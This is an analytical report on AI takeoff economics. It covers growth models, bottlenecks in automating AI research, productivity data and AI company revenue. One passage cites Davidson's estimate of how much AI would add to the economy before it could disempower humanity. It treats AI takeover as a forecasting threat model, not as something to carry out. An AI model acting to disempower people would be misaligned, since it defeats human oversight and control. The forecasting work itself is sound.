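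Korinek and Suh simulate such a combination, in which machines take over a large share of tasks within a few years and a long tail remains. The growth formula gives a rough estimate of the result. Suppose machines take over half of the remaining human tasks evenly over five years, then return to the past pace of automating 1.7 percent of the tasks still left each year. At σ = 0.3, if workers can move, growth averages 22 percent a year for five years and then drops to 2.5 percent. If they can't, it averages 6 percent and then drops to 0.7 percent. In the first case, output doubles within four years but never within one, so the economy meets Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, then returns to ordinary growth while humans still do half of those tasks.

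## Whether AI research is automated before the rest of the economy

The leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers, who do most of their work and can test most of their ideas on computers. If AI took over all of their work while nurses, builders and judges carried on as before, AI could improve very quickly with hardly any effect on world output. Suppose AI research makes up 0.1 percent of world output. Ten times as much research would directly add less than 1 percent, and any larger gain would come only after other firms used the better AI. A takeoff could then begin without first showing up in the growth figures, as Kokotajlo feared.

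### Davidson's compute-centric model

Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which also underlies the earlier simulations with a ceiling on automation, formalizes this scenario. It ranks tasks by the effective compute needed to train an AI that can do them. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, so AI can do more tasks as chips become more plentiful or software improves. Once AI does some of the work of improving chips and software, both improve faster, and AI becomes able to do the next tasks sooner. The model has separate parameters for how strongly tasks complement one another in producing goods and in research.

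Davidson guessed that an AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times the effective compute of an AI able to do a fifth of them, measured by economic value. He expected effective compute to grow between fivefold and a hundredfold a year at that stage, so the increase would take two to six years. Some of that growth would come from AI speeding up AI research. He thought that automating 20 percent of the cognitive tasks in AI research would speed it up by a factor of about 1.3, and automating 40 percent by about 1.8, slightly more than the 1.25 and 1.67 that Amdahl's law gives.

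The table shows how likely he thought AI was to go from being able to do 20 percent of cognitive tasks to 100 percent within a given time.

| Time from 20% to 100% | Cognitive tasks in the whole economy | Cognitive tasks in AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 25% | 10% |
| Under 3 years | 50% | 30% |
| Under 10 years | 80% | 70% |

AI research appears slower in the table because the period measured for it starts earlier. Davidson expected that an AI able to do a fifth of the economy's tasks would already be able to do more than a fifth of AI research, and would be speeding up its own development.

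These probabilities concern what AI could readily do, not what it would be used for. Davidson expected the economy to take about ten years to go from using AI for 20 percent of tasks to using it for over 95 percent, because firms adopt technology slowly, workers resist it and people are wary of handing over decisions. In AI research he expected use to follow ability closely, since regulators have less say there and AI companies badly want the advantage. A company might even keep its best model to itself and use it to build a better one, which would weaken Christiano's argument from profit. Even so, Davidson gave only about a 15 percent chance that AI would add less than $3 trillion a year to the economy before it could disempower humanity. That amount is 3 percent of world output, or about one year's normal growth. He called the 15 percent estimate especially shaky.

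He also thought in 2023 that AI able to do all cognitive tasks was unlikely by 2030, because he expected it to need an enormous amount of computing. He put the chance of AI going from 20 to 100 percent of these tasks within a year at 25 percent, or about 40 percent if it needed only a hundred-thousandth as much computing as he expected.

His later work concentrates on software, which can improve without waiting for new chip factories. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate a 60 percent chance that such an explosion, a runaway acceleration in which AI builds better AI, would compress more than three years of AI progress into one. Their estimate starts from AI that can already do all AI research, so it doesn't cover how long people will keep doing the last research tasks.

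### Bottlenecks inside research

Research is also made up of complementary tasks, so a missing task can hold it back just as it can hold back production in a factory. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) draws this point from 2025 work by the economist Benjamin Jones. When AI can help with only some parts of research, perhaps because it has poor judgement about what to try, each extra unit of computing power spent on running AI researchers adds less. Past experience supports the objection, since software libraries and laboratory machines have taken over much of researchers' work without causing an explosion of discoveries.

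Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applied the task model of Aghion and colleagues to AI research itself. AI can do a share α of research tasks, people do the rest, and σ between tasks is 0.61. Let L be the number of human researchers and X the amount of AI labour, measured in the same units. When AI labour is plentiful enough for people to keep to the tasks that AI can't do, research effort equals

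[ α^(1/σ) · X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) · L^((σ−1)/σ) ]^(σ/(σ−1))

Beyond that point, people return to some of the automated tasks, and effort is L + X. The table applies this to a laboratory whose human researchers, working alone, produce 1 unit of effort.

| AI labour relative to human researchers | AI can do 50% of tasks | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.3 | 11 | 11 |
| 1,000 times | 5.8 | 207 | 960 |
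| No limit | 5.9 | 370 | 134,000 |

When AI can do half the tasks, a hundred times as much AI labour raises research effort by only about a third, because the tasks that people still have to do limit progress. When AI can do 90 percent of the tasks, the same increase raises effort 19-fold. But if AI labour stays at ten times human labour, going from 90 to 99 percent adds nothing, because the same amount of AI labour has to cover more tasks.

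A developer could have far more than ten AI workers for every person. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI's computers could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers if expert-level AI costs no more to run than current models. But this would use all of the company's capacity for running models, leaving none for customers.

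In Tadepalli's model, progress can explode even though people always keep some research tasks, but only if two returns both exceed 1. The efficiency return is how many times the output of AI labour from a given stock of chips doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The capability return is the same measure for the ceiling that human tasks place on research, shown in the last row of the table. If either return is below 1, each round of progress eventually yields less research effort than the next round requires, and growth slows.

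Tadepalli estimates the capability return at 3.45, using METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. The efficiency return is only 1.07, and both estimates are very uncertain. An explosion occurs in 49 percent of his simulations, ranging from none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress to 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

Strong complementarity between research tasks matters less here than the objection suggests, and less than how fast the human share shrinks. The capability return is proportional to 1/(1−σ), so if nothing else in the estimate changed, it would be 1.9 at σ = 0.3 and still 1.3 if research needed its tasks in fixed proportions (σ = 0).

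There are good reasons to expect the set of tasks that still need people to shrink faster in AI research than elsewhere. Chan and colleagues note that the work is mostly digital, that much of it has clear measures of success, and that AI companies have unmatched data on how their own staff do it. AI research also covers fewer kinds of task than the economy as a whole, and a company can change its research methods without asking a regulator or persuading customers. These features remove many of the obstacles that could keep people in the process, although they don't make one research task a better substitute for another.

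### Chips and time as scarce inputs

Tadepalli counts only the computing power that runs AI researchers. They also need computing power for experiments, and even a fully automated laboratory could run short of it. This possible shortage is the main reason to doubt that software alone could drive an explosion.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* gives two conflicting estimates of how easily computing power and researchers can substitute for each other, because it measures computing power in two ways. The estimate is higher when the measure is raw computing power, and lower when it is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models.

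Suppose a company has a third as much computing power for research as for training its main model. It can then run a third of one full-size experiment, or 333 experiments at a thousandth of full size. If better algorithms halve the computing needed for any given result, the company will also train a more advanced main model, and its experiments will have to become more advanced too, so it can still run only 333. On this view, better software does not relieve the shortage, and a software-only explosion would be possible only if ideas became easier to find as research advanced. The economists who made the estimates find this fairly implausible.

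The data can't show which view is right. Lacking better figures, the economists took the ratio of one to three from a report about OpenAI in 2024 and applied it to four companies over a decade. This assumes that the number of full-size experiments never changed, so they warn that the lower estimate could be badly wrong. More than a year later, Chan and colleagues still describe the evidence on computing as mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest models, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, and better methods might let them extrapolate more.

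A middle value of σ would also stop an explosion early. Suppose half of research spending goes on experiments and σ between experiments and researchers is 0.7, the figure Epoch AI borrows from an earlier estimate for capital and labour in American manufacturing. An unlimited number of AI researchers would then raise research effort only fivefold until the company got more chips.

Even with enough chips, ideas may get harder to find. Chan and colleagues use r for the return to research effort after full automation. Progress accelerates only if r exceeds 1. Published central estimates for three fields of AI research run from 1.2 to 1.9. If r stayed at their average and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. However, in two of the three fields the range of uncertainty extends well below 1. The estimates also come from years when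 computing power was growing rapidly, so they may include gains that came from more chips rather than from research effort.

Research also takes time. Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that AI capability can't approach infinity by a fixed date unless the time needed for each round of improvement falls towards zero. Large training runs can last three months or more. If each round took three months and made AI three times as capable, AI would be 81 times as capable after a year. Most firms couldn't adapt nearly that fast, so Ord's result does little to rule out a sudden takeoff.

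### From automated research to economic growth

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that AI's main effect will come through ordinary work rather than research and development (R&D). In the United States, private R&D adds about 0.2 percentage points to annual productivity growth, and public R&D adds about the same. Together they account for about a fifth of the growth in output per hour worked, which has averaged 1.9 percent a year since 1988. Employers spend about 20 times as much on all labour as on R&D labour, so there is far more to gain from automating other work.

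Epoch AI accepts that automating all R&D, and nothing else, would still add at least a few percentage points to growth. For example, if R&D contributed ten times as much as it does now, its contribution would rise from 0.4 points to 4. That would be visible in the statistics, but these figures cover R&D in every industry, and AI research is a small part of that.

Epoch AI also doubts that research will be automated first. It looked at 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for six of them, including only one of the five most important. The other eight involve work such as handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and directing studies. An AI that could do the whole job could already do much of the work in other jobs, so Epoch AI expects a takeoff to be "diffuse and salient", with large and obvious disruption to ordinary jobs before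 any explosion in science.

This argument is strong for medicine but weaker for AI, where the experiments run on chips. Economic value is also a poor guide to which work AI companies will automate first, because a company that speeds up its own research gets ahead of its rivals, whatever that research is worth to the economy. But Epoch AI is right that research takes broad skills, such as managing long projects and working with other people. An AI with those skills could do many other office jobs too. AI research may therefore be automated long before physical work, but only shortly before most other work on computers.

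Automating AI research may also do little for the economy by itself. Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically even without automated R&D, while automating R&D alone might not. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI might become much better at AI research without becoming much better at other valuable work. For instance, it could learn to improve training methods very quickly but still lack the data to run a warehouse.

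Others believe that automated AI researchers would soon remove the remaining obstacles. In slides from 2025, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues discussed a version of this claim in which millions of automated researchers solve every problem that still prevents full automation elsewhere. Their full treatment, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), divides research into sectors, so that better AI software can speed up research on chips, for example, which in turn speeds up research on software. Higher output also pays for more research in every sector. Growth explodes if these effects together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

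Suppose each doubling of software research effort leads to only 0.8 of a further doubling, so that progress in software alone dies out. If, in a simple case where the effects add up, faster chip research contributes 0.15 and higher output contributes 0.1, the total is 1.05 and growth explodes. In a simulation based on recent AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that full automation of software research and only 5 percent automation in other sectors make growth infinite within six years. Bottlenecks don't change the result if machines take over the remaining tasks quickly enough.

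The simulation is simple, and Chan and colleagues point out that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate. If it is roughly right, most of the economy could still depend on people when the explosion begins. How much warning there would be depends on which effect drives the explosion. An explosion in software alone could happen inside a few companies with little effect on output, but one that needed higher output to pay for research would have to raise measured growth first.

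### How far AI has taken over AI research

Company figures suggest that AI research is now well ahead of the rest of the economy in automation. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that the share of its R&D work AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. If the remaining share kept falling at that rate, it would halve every year, compared with about every 41 years for the human share of tasks in private business. But the figures are one company's estimates of its own work over five months, and the easiest tasks were probably automated first. At σ = 0.61, even unlimited AI labour on 26 percent of tasks would raise research effort only 2.2-fold.

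Much of the remaining human work is deciding what to try and what to conclude from the results, which AI researchers call research taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured part of it with eight open-ended problems, such as choosing training data and fine-tuning a model. The AI being tested designs the experiments and interprets the results. A separate coding agent, the same one in every attempt, writes the code and runs it on a single AI chip. Each attempt gets 40 hours of chip time and at most 120 hours in total.

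For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, who worked with the same coding agent and limits. At least two experts tried each problem, and the best attempt became the standard. An AI scores 2 if it needs 20 hours of chip time to match a result that took the expert 40. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The best models' scores have doubled about every three months since December 2025, after previously doubling every 14 months.

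This is direct evidence on the shortage of chips. An AI that chooses experiments 2.3 times as well gets as much from one chip as an expert would from a chip 2.3 times as fast. More thinking may also replace some experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn had an older model, Opus 5.0, think longer between experiments, it used chip time about 1.4 times as efficiently, although the difference could be due to chance.

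Their other measure, the quality of the final result regardless of chip time, has doubled only every 14.6 months since 2023 and shows no such acceleration. AI now reaches an expert's result much sooner, but the quality of its work at the end of the 40 hours is improving far more slowly.

The problems are also easier to work on than most research at the leading companies, because they run on one chip and give quick, reliable scores. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, Opus 5.0's score relative to experts who had been able to see it fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The best experts repeated experiments to check whether an improvement was just luck, but another model, Fable 5.1, rarely did. None of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a truly new method, but neither did any of the experts' submissions.

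The benchmark also leaves out the choice of which problems to work on, where AI looks weaker. Anthropic tested this with 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, asking the AI to pick the proposal in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that other human researchers would agree with these preferences 77 percent of the time. Its model Fable 5 scored 60 percent at best, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The test measures agreement with experts rather than whether the chosen projects succeed, so an AI with better judgement than the experts could also score badly.

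Cunningham and colleagues measure AI progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. They calculate that progress would keep accelerating without more chips or people only if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. From the speed-ups that AI engineers report, they estimate that each point currently adds about 9 percent, and they think this figure is rising.

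That figure doesn't include the effect of choosing better experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn added this effect, assuming their results carry over to research at the leading companies. With it included, progress in a fully automated laboratory would sustain itself across most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for the benefit of better researchers. If a third of research spending still went to people, progress would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and nowhere in the range if experiments took more than about 30 percent of spending. A company that had automated two thirds of its research could therefore see AI progress speed up for a while and then slow down until AI took over the rest.

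## Whether today's modest productivity gains reflect bottlenecks or slow adoption

AI agents can now finish many software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but productivity growth has changed little. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour in American business outside farming was 2.4 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, compared with average growth of 2.2 percent a year since 1947. The annualized growth rate for that quarter alone was 4.9 percent, the fastest since 2020, but quarterly figures vary widely, and the bureau first estimated that rate at 3.6 percent.

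Productivity has risen by 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent in the previous business cycle. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that the causes of this pickup probably predate generative AI, and that AI's effect on productivity is small so far. They did most of their analysis in June, before the strong third quarter.

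National productivity figures are of little use for predicting what comes next. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, for instance, paths that lead to very different futures look alike for about 75 years. Evidence on who uses AI and what they gain from it is more informative.

### Growth from building AI

GDP also includes the cost of building data centres, which reflects what investors expect from AI rather than what its users produce with it. American GDP grew at an annual rate of 2.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026 and 4.3 percent in the third, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Growth has averaged 3.1 percent since 1947, according to Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026).

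Estimates of AI's contribution to this growth differ widely. PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) gives the highest share in its title. EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026) cites an estimate by Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo. But in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn finds that computer and software investment added about as much to third-quarter growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted.

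Imports probably account for much of the disagreement. GDP counts only what a country produces. If a company buys $100 million of servers and $90 million of that goes on imports, investment rises by $100 million but GDP rises by only $10 million, because statisticians subtract the imports.

Jason Furman, formerly President Obama's chief economic adviser, puts spending on data centres and the equipment in them at about 2.5 percent of GDP, or $840 billion a year, in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* (2026). The part above the earlier trend has reached 1.3 percent of GDP, and imports supply about 1 percentage point of that. Using the Federal Reserve's model of the economy, he estimates that the buildout has raised GDP by only 0.3 percent since mid-2024, which is less than 0.15 percentage points a year. The estimate rises to 0.6 percent when it includes the stock market boom, which encourages shareholders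 to spend more.

The simulation leaves out any productivity gains from AI. Furman believes that these have begun, but he calls the signs "debatable and not large".

The doubling test uses world output, where imports don't cancel out because some other country produces them. The extra American spending is around $440 billion a year, or 0.4 percent of world output. Even if none of it displaced other investment, it would have added only about 0.2 percentage points to annual world growth since mid-2024.

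### What each explanation predicts

Bottlenecks are one possible reason why better AI has not raised output more. If they are the reason, even people who use AI constantly would save a lot of time on individual tasks but finish little more work overall.

If slow adoption is to blame, heavy users should already produce much more, and there should be few of them.

Official statistics may also miss some of the gains. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) points out that statisticians often infer the output of services from revenue, so falling prices can distort the result. If official statistics are missing gains this way, direct counts such as cases resolved or programs released should rise faster than official output. Measurement errors can also exaggerate AI's benefits. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*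 notes that some data are based on the assumption that people put all the time they save to productive use.

Forecasts depend on whether bottlenecks or slow adoption explain today's modest gains. Suppose AI has so far raised output per worker by 2 percent. If a tenth of workers produce 20 percent more and the rest don't use AI, output will rise by almost another 18 percent once everyone catches up, even if AI doesn't improve. If instead everyone already uses AI and produces 2 percent more, wider use adds nothing. Output then won't grow further until AI takes over the tasks that limit it or firms find a way around them.

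### Many users, few heavy ones

About 18 percent of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, according to the Census Bureau survey described in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen, 2026). The share is now about a quarter overall and above 60 percent among computing and publishing firms, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026).

Other surveys give much higher figures. American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* cites one in which 69 percent of businesses reported using AI. Central banks and a university conducted that survey between November 2025 and January 2026, asking nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. The Census survey asks only about the previous two weeks and includes many small firms, which use AI less.

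Neither survey measures how much people use AI. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53 percent of American employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent use it daily.

If each of these daily users produces 15 percent more than before and nobody else gains, output per worker is roughly 2.4 percent higher. Spread over the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT, that is about 0.6 percentage points a year, which would be easy to miss among other changes in productivity. If they produced 50 percent more, the total gain would be about 8 percent, or nearly 2 points a year, and productivity growth would be almost double its usual rate. Growth has not risen that much, so even with slow adoption, daily users can't have made gains that large unless something else has held productivity down.

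Daron Acemoglu used similar arithmetic in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025) to forecast the next ten years. He started with the roughly 20 percent of tasks that AI can affect and assumed that 23 percent of these would be worth automating within the decade, a figure from an MIT-led study of computer vision, *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Thompson and colleagues, 2024). That leaves 4.6 percent of all tasks. With an average cost saving of about 14 percent on these tasks, productivity rises by less than 0.7 percent over the decade. If 80 percent of the exposed tasks were worth automating, the same method would give 2.3 percent. Acemoglu's small forecast therefore depends heavily on slow adoption, and his assumed cost savings are based on early AI tools.

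If AI is raising productivity, the effect should appear first in the industries that use it most. Soto and colleagues compared industries by their exposure to AI and found that productivity grows faster in information, finance and professional services than in less exposed industries, but that the trends in all the groups have been fairly steady. This is only weak evidence against large gains for heavy users, because a firm that uses AI once in two weeks counts as an adopter in the Census data.

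*The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, August 2026) found that 37 percent of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, little different from 39 percent in the 2025 survey. This also suggests that slow adoption isn't the only obstacle, since the share should otherwise have risen as use spread. But competition can force firms to pass their savings on to customers, and the survey question doesn't show whether the reported effects were larger than before.

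American executives surveyed in *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) are more positive. They report that AI has raised productivity, mainly by helping their firms innovate and attract demand rather than by cutting costs. Measured gains are smaller than those they perceive. Some of the difference may be real output missing from the figures, because better products are harder to measure than lower costs. Executives may also overestimate AI's benefits, as software developers have in controlled trials.

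### From single tasks to whole firms

Researchers have measured AI's effects on units of work that vary widely in size. In a 2023 experiment, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang had professionals write short business documents with and without ChatGPT. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed customer-support agents as their employer introduced an AI assistant. Zheyuan Cui and colleagues (2026) combined three experiments in which randomly chosen developers at large companies received a coding assistant.

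Other studies cover more of the job. Eleanor Dillon and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, gave randomly chosen office workers an AI assistant for email, meetings and writing. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked their answers to official pay records. Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption, Productivity and Employment*, compared entire firms in Europe.

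| What the researchers studied | Sample | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a short document | 453 professionals | 40% less time |
| Customer-support conversations | Over 5,000 agents | About 15% more problems solved per hour |
| Coding tasks within companies | 4,867 developers | 26% more tasks completed |
| The working week of office staff | 7,137 workers at 66 firms | Two hours less email a week for those who used it |
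| Whole jobs | 25,000 Danish workers | 3% of working time saved, no clear effect on pay or hours |
| Whole firms | Over 12,000 European firms | About 4% more output per worker |

The effects are much smaller for jobs and firms than for single tasks. Part of the difference is arithmetic. If writing fills a tenth of the week, cutting the time it takes by 40 percent saves only 4 percent of the week. The studies also tested different tools in different years. The Danish surveys date from 2023 and 2024, so they can't measure how much 2026 agents help people who use them all day.

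In the study by Dillon and colleagues, workers spent less time on email and worked less outside normal hours, but the researchers could not detect any change in the amount or mix of their other work. We would expect this if bottlenecks were limiting productivity gains, because workers can write emails faster on their own but can't spend less time in meetings unless their colleagues change too. Some of the benefit came as free time, which official output figures don't include.

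The customer-support study suggests another limit. New agents solved about a third more problems per hour, while the most experienced ones gained almost nothing. The assistant had learned from the best agents' conversations and suggested their methods to others. This kind of gain stops growing once everyone has caught up, so applying the average effect to all workers would exaggerate the benefit of wider adoption. AI that can do parts of the job itself does not have this limit.

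Software development is the best place to test the effects of heavy AI use, because developers adopted AI early and use it a lot. Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied more than 100,000 developers and found much larger gains in code written than in software released. This gap fits bottlenecks better than slow adoption, since these developers were already using the tools. Mismeasurement of GDP can't explain the gap, because the researchers counted the software directly.

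Developers' estimates of how much time AI saves them are unreliable. In a 2025 trial by the research group METR, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and AI was randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. They took 19 percent longer with AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them 20 percent faster. METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and reported in early 2026 that returning programmers took about 18 percent less time with AI, although the margin of error included no effect. Many programmers had become unwilling to do certain tasks without AI. If those were the tasks where AI helps most, the true saving is larger than the measured one.

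The change between the two trials means that bottlenecks found with one generation of tools may not last into the next. Shen and Tamkin's small trial, which found no clear time saving, also predates the newest agents. In the Remote Labor Index, the best agent still fails on more than half of the projects, which a person then has to finish or redo.

The European study is the best evidence for slow adoption. Output per worker rose more in firms that also invested in software and staff training, which suggests that some users gain little because they have not yet adapted. However, firms that invest in training may also be better managed in other ways.

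### Electric motors and the J-curve

Firms have taken a long time to adapt to new technology before, and the example economists cite most often is the electrification of factories. Edison opened his first power stations in 1882. According to Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and their share took roughly two more decades to reach half.

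A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove all its machines through shafts and belts. The machines that needed the most power stood closest to the shaft, often on several floors. The first factories to electrify replaced the engine with a large motor and changed nothing else. They saved some fuel, but the shafts still determined the layout. Later, engineers put a small motor on each machine. Factories could then spread out on a single floor, arrange machines in the order of the work, and stop one machine without stopping the others. Manufacturing productivity growth rose sharply in the 1920s, and David found that the spread of electric motors could account statistically for about half of the acceleration.

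For most of the period before 1920, most factories had not electrified, which is slow adoption. But factories that had replaced only the engine with an electric motor had already adopted electricity, and they gained little because their old layout was a bottleneck. A 1905 study of these factories might have found results similar to those of today's AI studies. The bottleneck was temporary, but removing it required new buildings.

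Firms can adopt AI faster than they adopted electric motors, because it runs on computers they already own. A quarter of American firms use it after four years. That figure is not directly comparable with David's, because it counts any use, while his measures how much of the work the motors did. The precedent also supports only part of the case for rapid growth, because electrification did not permanently raise growth in American income per person above 2 percent a year.

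Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson (2021) explained in *The Productivity J-Curve* how this kind of adaptation can distort productivity statistics. Suppose a firm's 100 workers make 100 units a day. Ten of them then spend a year redesigning the process around AI instead of making units. Output falls to 90, so measured productivity drops by 10 percent, although the ten have created something valuable that the national accounts mostly leave out. The next year, all 100 workers return to production and make 120 units a day. Measured productivity rises by a third, although it is only 20 percent higher than before the redesign. The curve is named for the J shape that measured productivity traces as it dips and then climbs.

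When Brynjolfsson and colleagues included the hidden investment that went with computer hardware and software, their estimate of American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than the official figure.

Hidden investment in AI would have to be very large to matter much now. If it stayed constant, it would lower measured output by the same amount every year, so it wouldn't lower growth. To hide one percentage point of growth in a year, American firms would have to increase their uncounted work by about $340 billion, or the pay of more than two million workers at $150,000 each. To hide another point the next year, they would have to add as much again.

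Survey evidence suggests that few firms are doing this. Baslandze and colleagues describe adoption as shallow and find that most firms rent AI from suppliers rather than building up much capital of their own. The J-curve may therefore be hiding some gains, but probably not large ones. It is more useful as a reason to expect gains later if firms reorganise.

Many firms may still be waiting to adopt AI. Peyman Shahidi, who developed the model of AI chains with Demirer and others, said that for firms below the model's threshold, "the costs of adopting AI dominate the gains" (Burnham, in *How AI is reshaping workflows and redefining jobs*). In the model, the threshold depends on AI quality as well as on the firm, so better AI could lead these firms to adopt it without much effort by managers.

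### AI revenue and the argument from profit

Christiano argued that AI just short of transformative would already be very profitable. Part of this claim can now be tested directly using the accounts of the largest AI companies. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, takes Anthropic's revenue from its filing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI has published no such filing, and its figures come from press reports, including The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

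| Revenue | Third quarter 2025 | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1.4 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| OpenAI | About $3.8 billion | $6.7 billion | $10.0 billion |

Anthropic and OpenAI together took in about five times as much as a year earlier. Their combined revenue is $108 billion at an annual rate, or about 0.1 percent of world output. This sum is approximate because Anthropic includes sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026).

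The fast growth in AI revenue contradicts the strictest version of backloaded value, in which AI earns little until it can do a whole process alone. Customers already pay large sums for AI that needs people to direct it and check its work. Total spending is still far too small to show up in world economic growth, which is consistent with every position in the dispute.

AI companies' revenue can also grow fast without affecting GDP. A company that spends $1 million on AI and produces no more than before lowers its contribution to GDP by $1 million, which offsets what the AI company and its suppliers add. GDP rises only if customers produce more or put the people and materials they save to other uses. Customers' spending shows that they expect a benefit, but McKinsey's survey suggests that many have yet to see one in their profits.

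Christiano thought a slow takeoff was very likely if AI first earned tens of trillions of dollars. The two companies' revenue grew by 48 percent from the second quarter to the third, a pace of 4.7-fold a year. At that pace, it would reach $1 trillion a year in early 2028 and $10 trillion in mid-2029. If it only doubled every year, it would not reach $1 trillion until late 2029. So if AI transformed the world in 2028, its revenue beforehand would probably be at most about 1 percent of world output, far short of tens of trillions.

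If we treat revenue as a measure of AI output, growth of 4.7-fold a year leads to a fast takeoff in Christiano's additive model, where the threshold between slow and fast is 3.2-fold. If AI and people are only imperfect substitutes (σ = 2), the threshold rises to about 6.7-fold, and the same growth leads to a slow takeoff. So even if growth continues at this pace, the revenue figures alone don't determine the result of the doubling test.

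Revenue growth at Anthropic and OpenAI is already slowing. Anthropic's revenue rose by 144 percent in the second quarter and 47 percent in the third. The company told investors it does not expect comparable growth to continue, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of September and no higher at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

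Neither company has earned anything like the "absurd profits" in Christiano's argument. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, its only profitable quarter of the last seven, and lost $567 million in the third. OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion, more than its revenue. Much of the companies' spending goes on computing power, including what they need to develop their next models.

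AI companies can earn low profits even if AI creates a lot of value, because competition passes some of that value to customers. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. Christiano's argument requires only that someone finds the weaker AI worth building, and investors clearly do. Anthropic alone has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing. That commitment is also close to his prediction that the industry would invest trillions before AI transformed the world, and it weakens Yudkowsky's objection that investors might overlook the approach that works.

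Investors are still betting on future value. American spending on data centres and their equipment is almost eight times the two companies' combined revenue, although some of that spending serves other purposes and other firms also sell AI. Investors would also fund years of losses if they expected most of the value to come from automating the last tasks, so the current spending is not evidence that large gains in output will come early.
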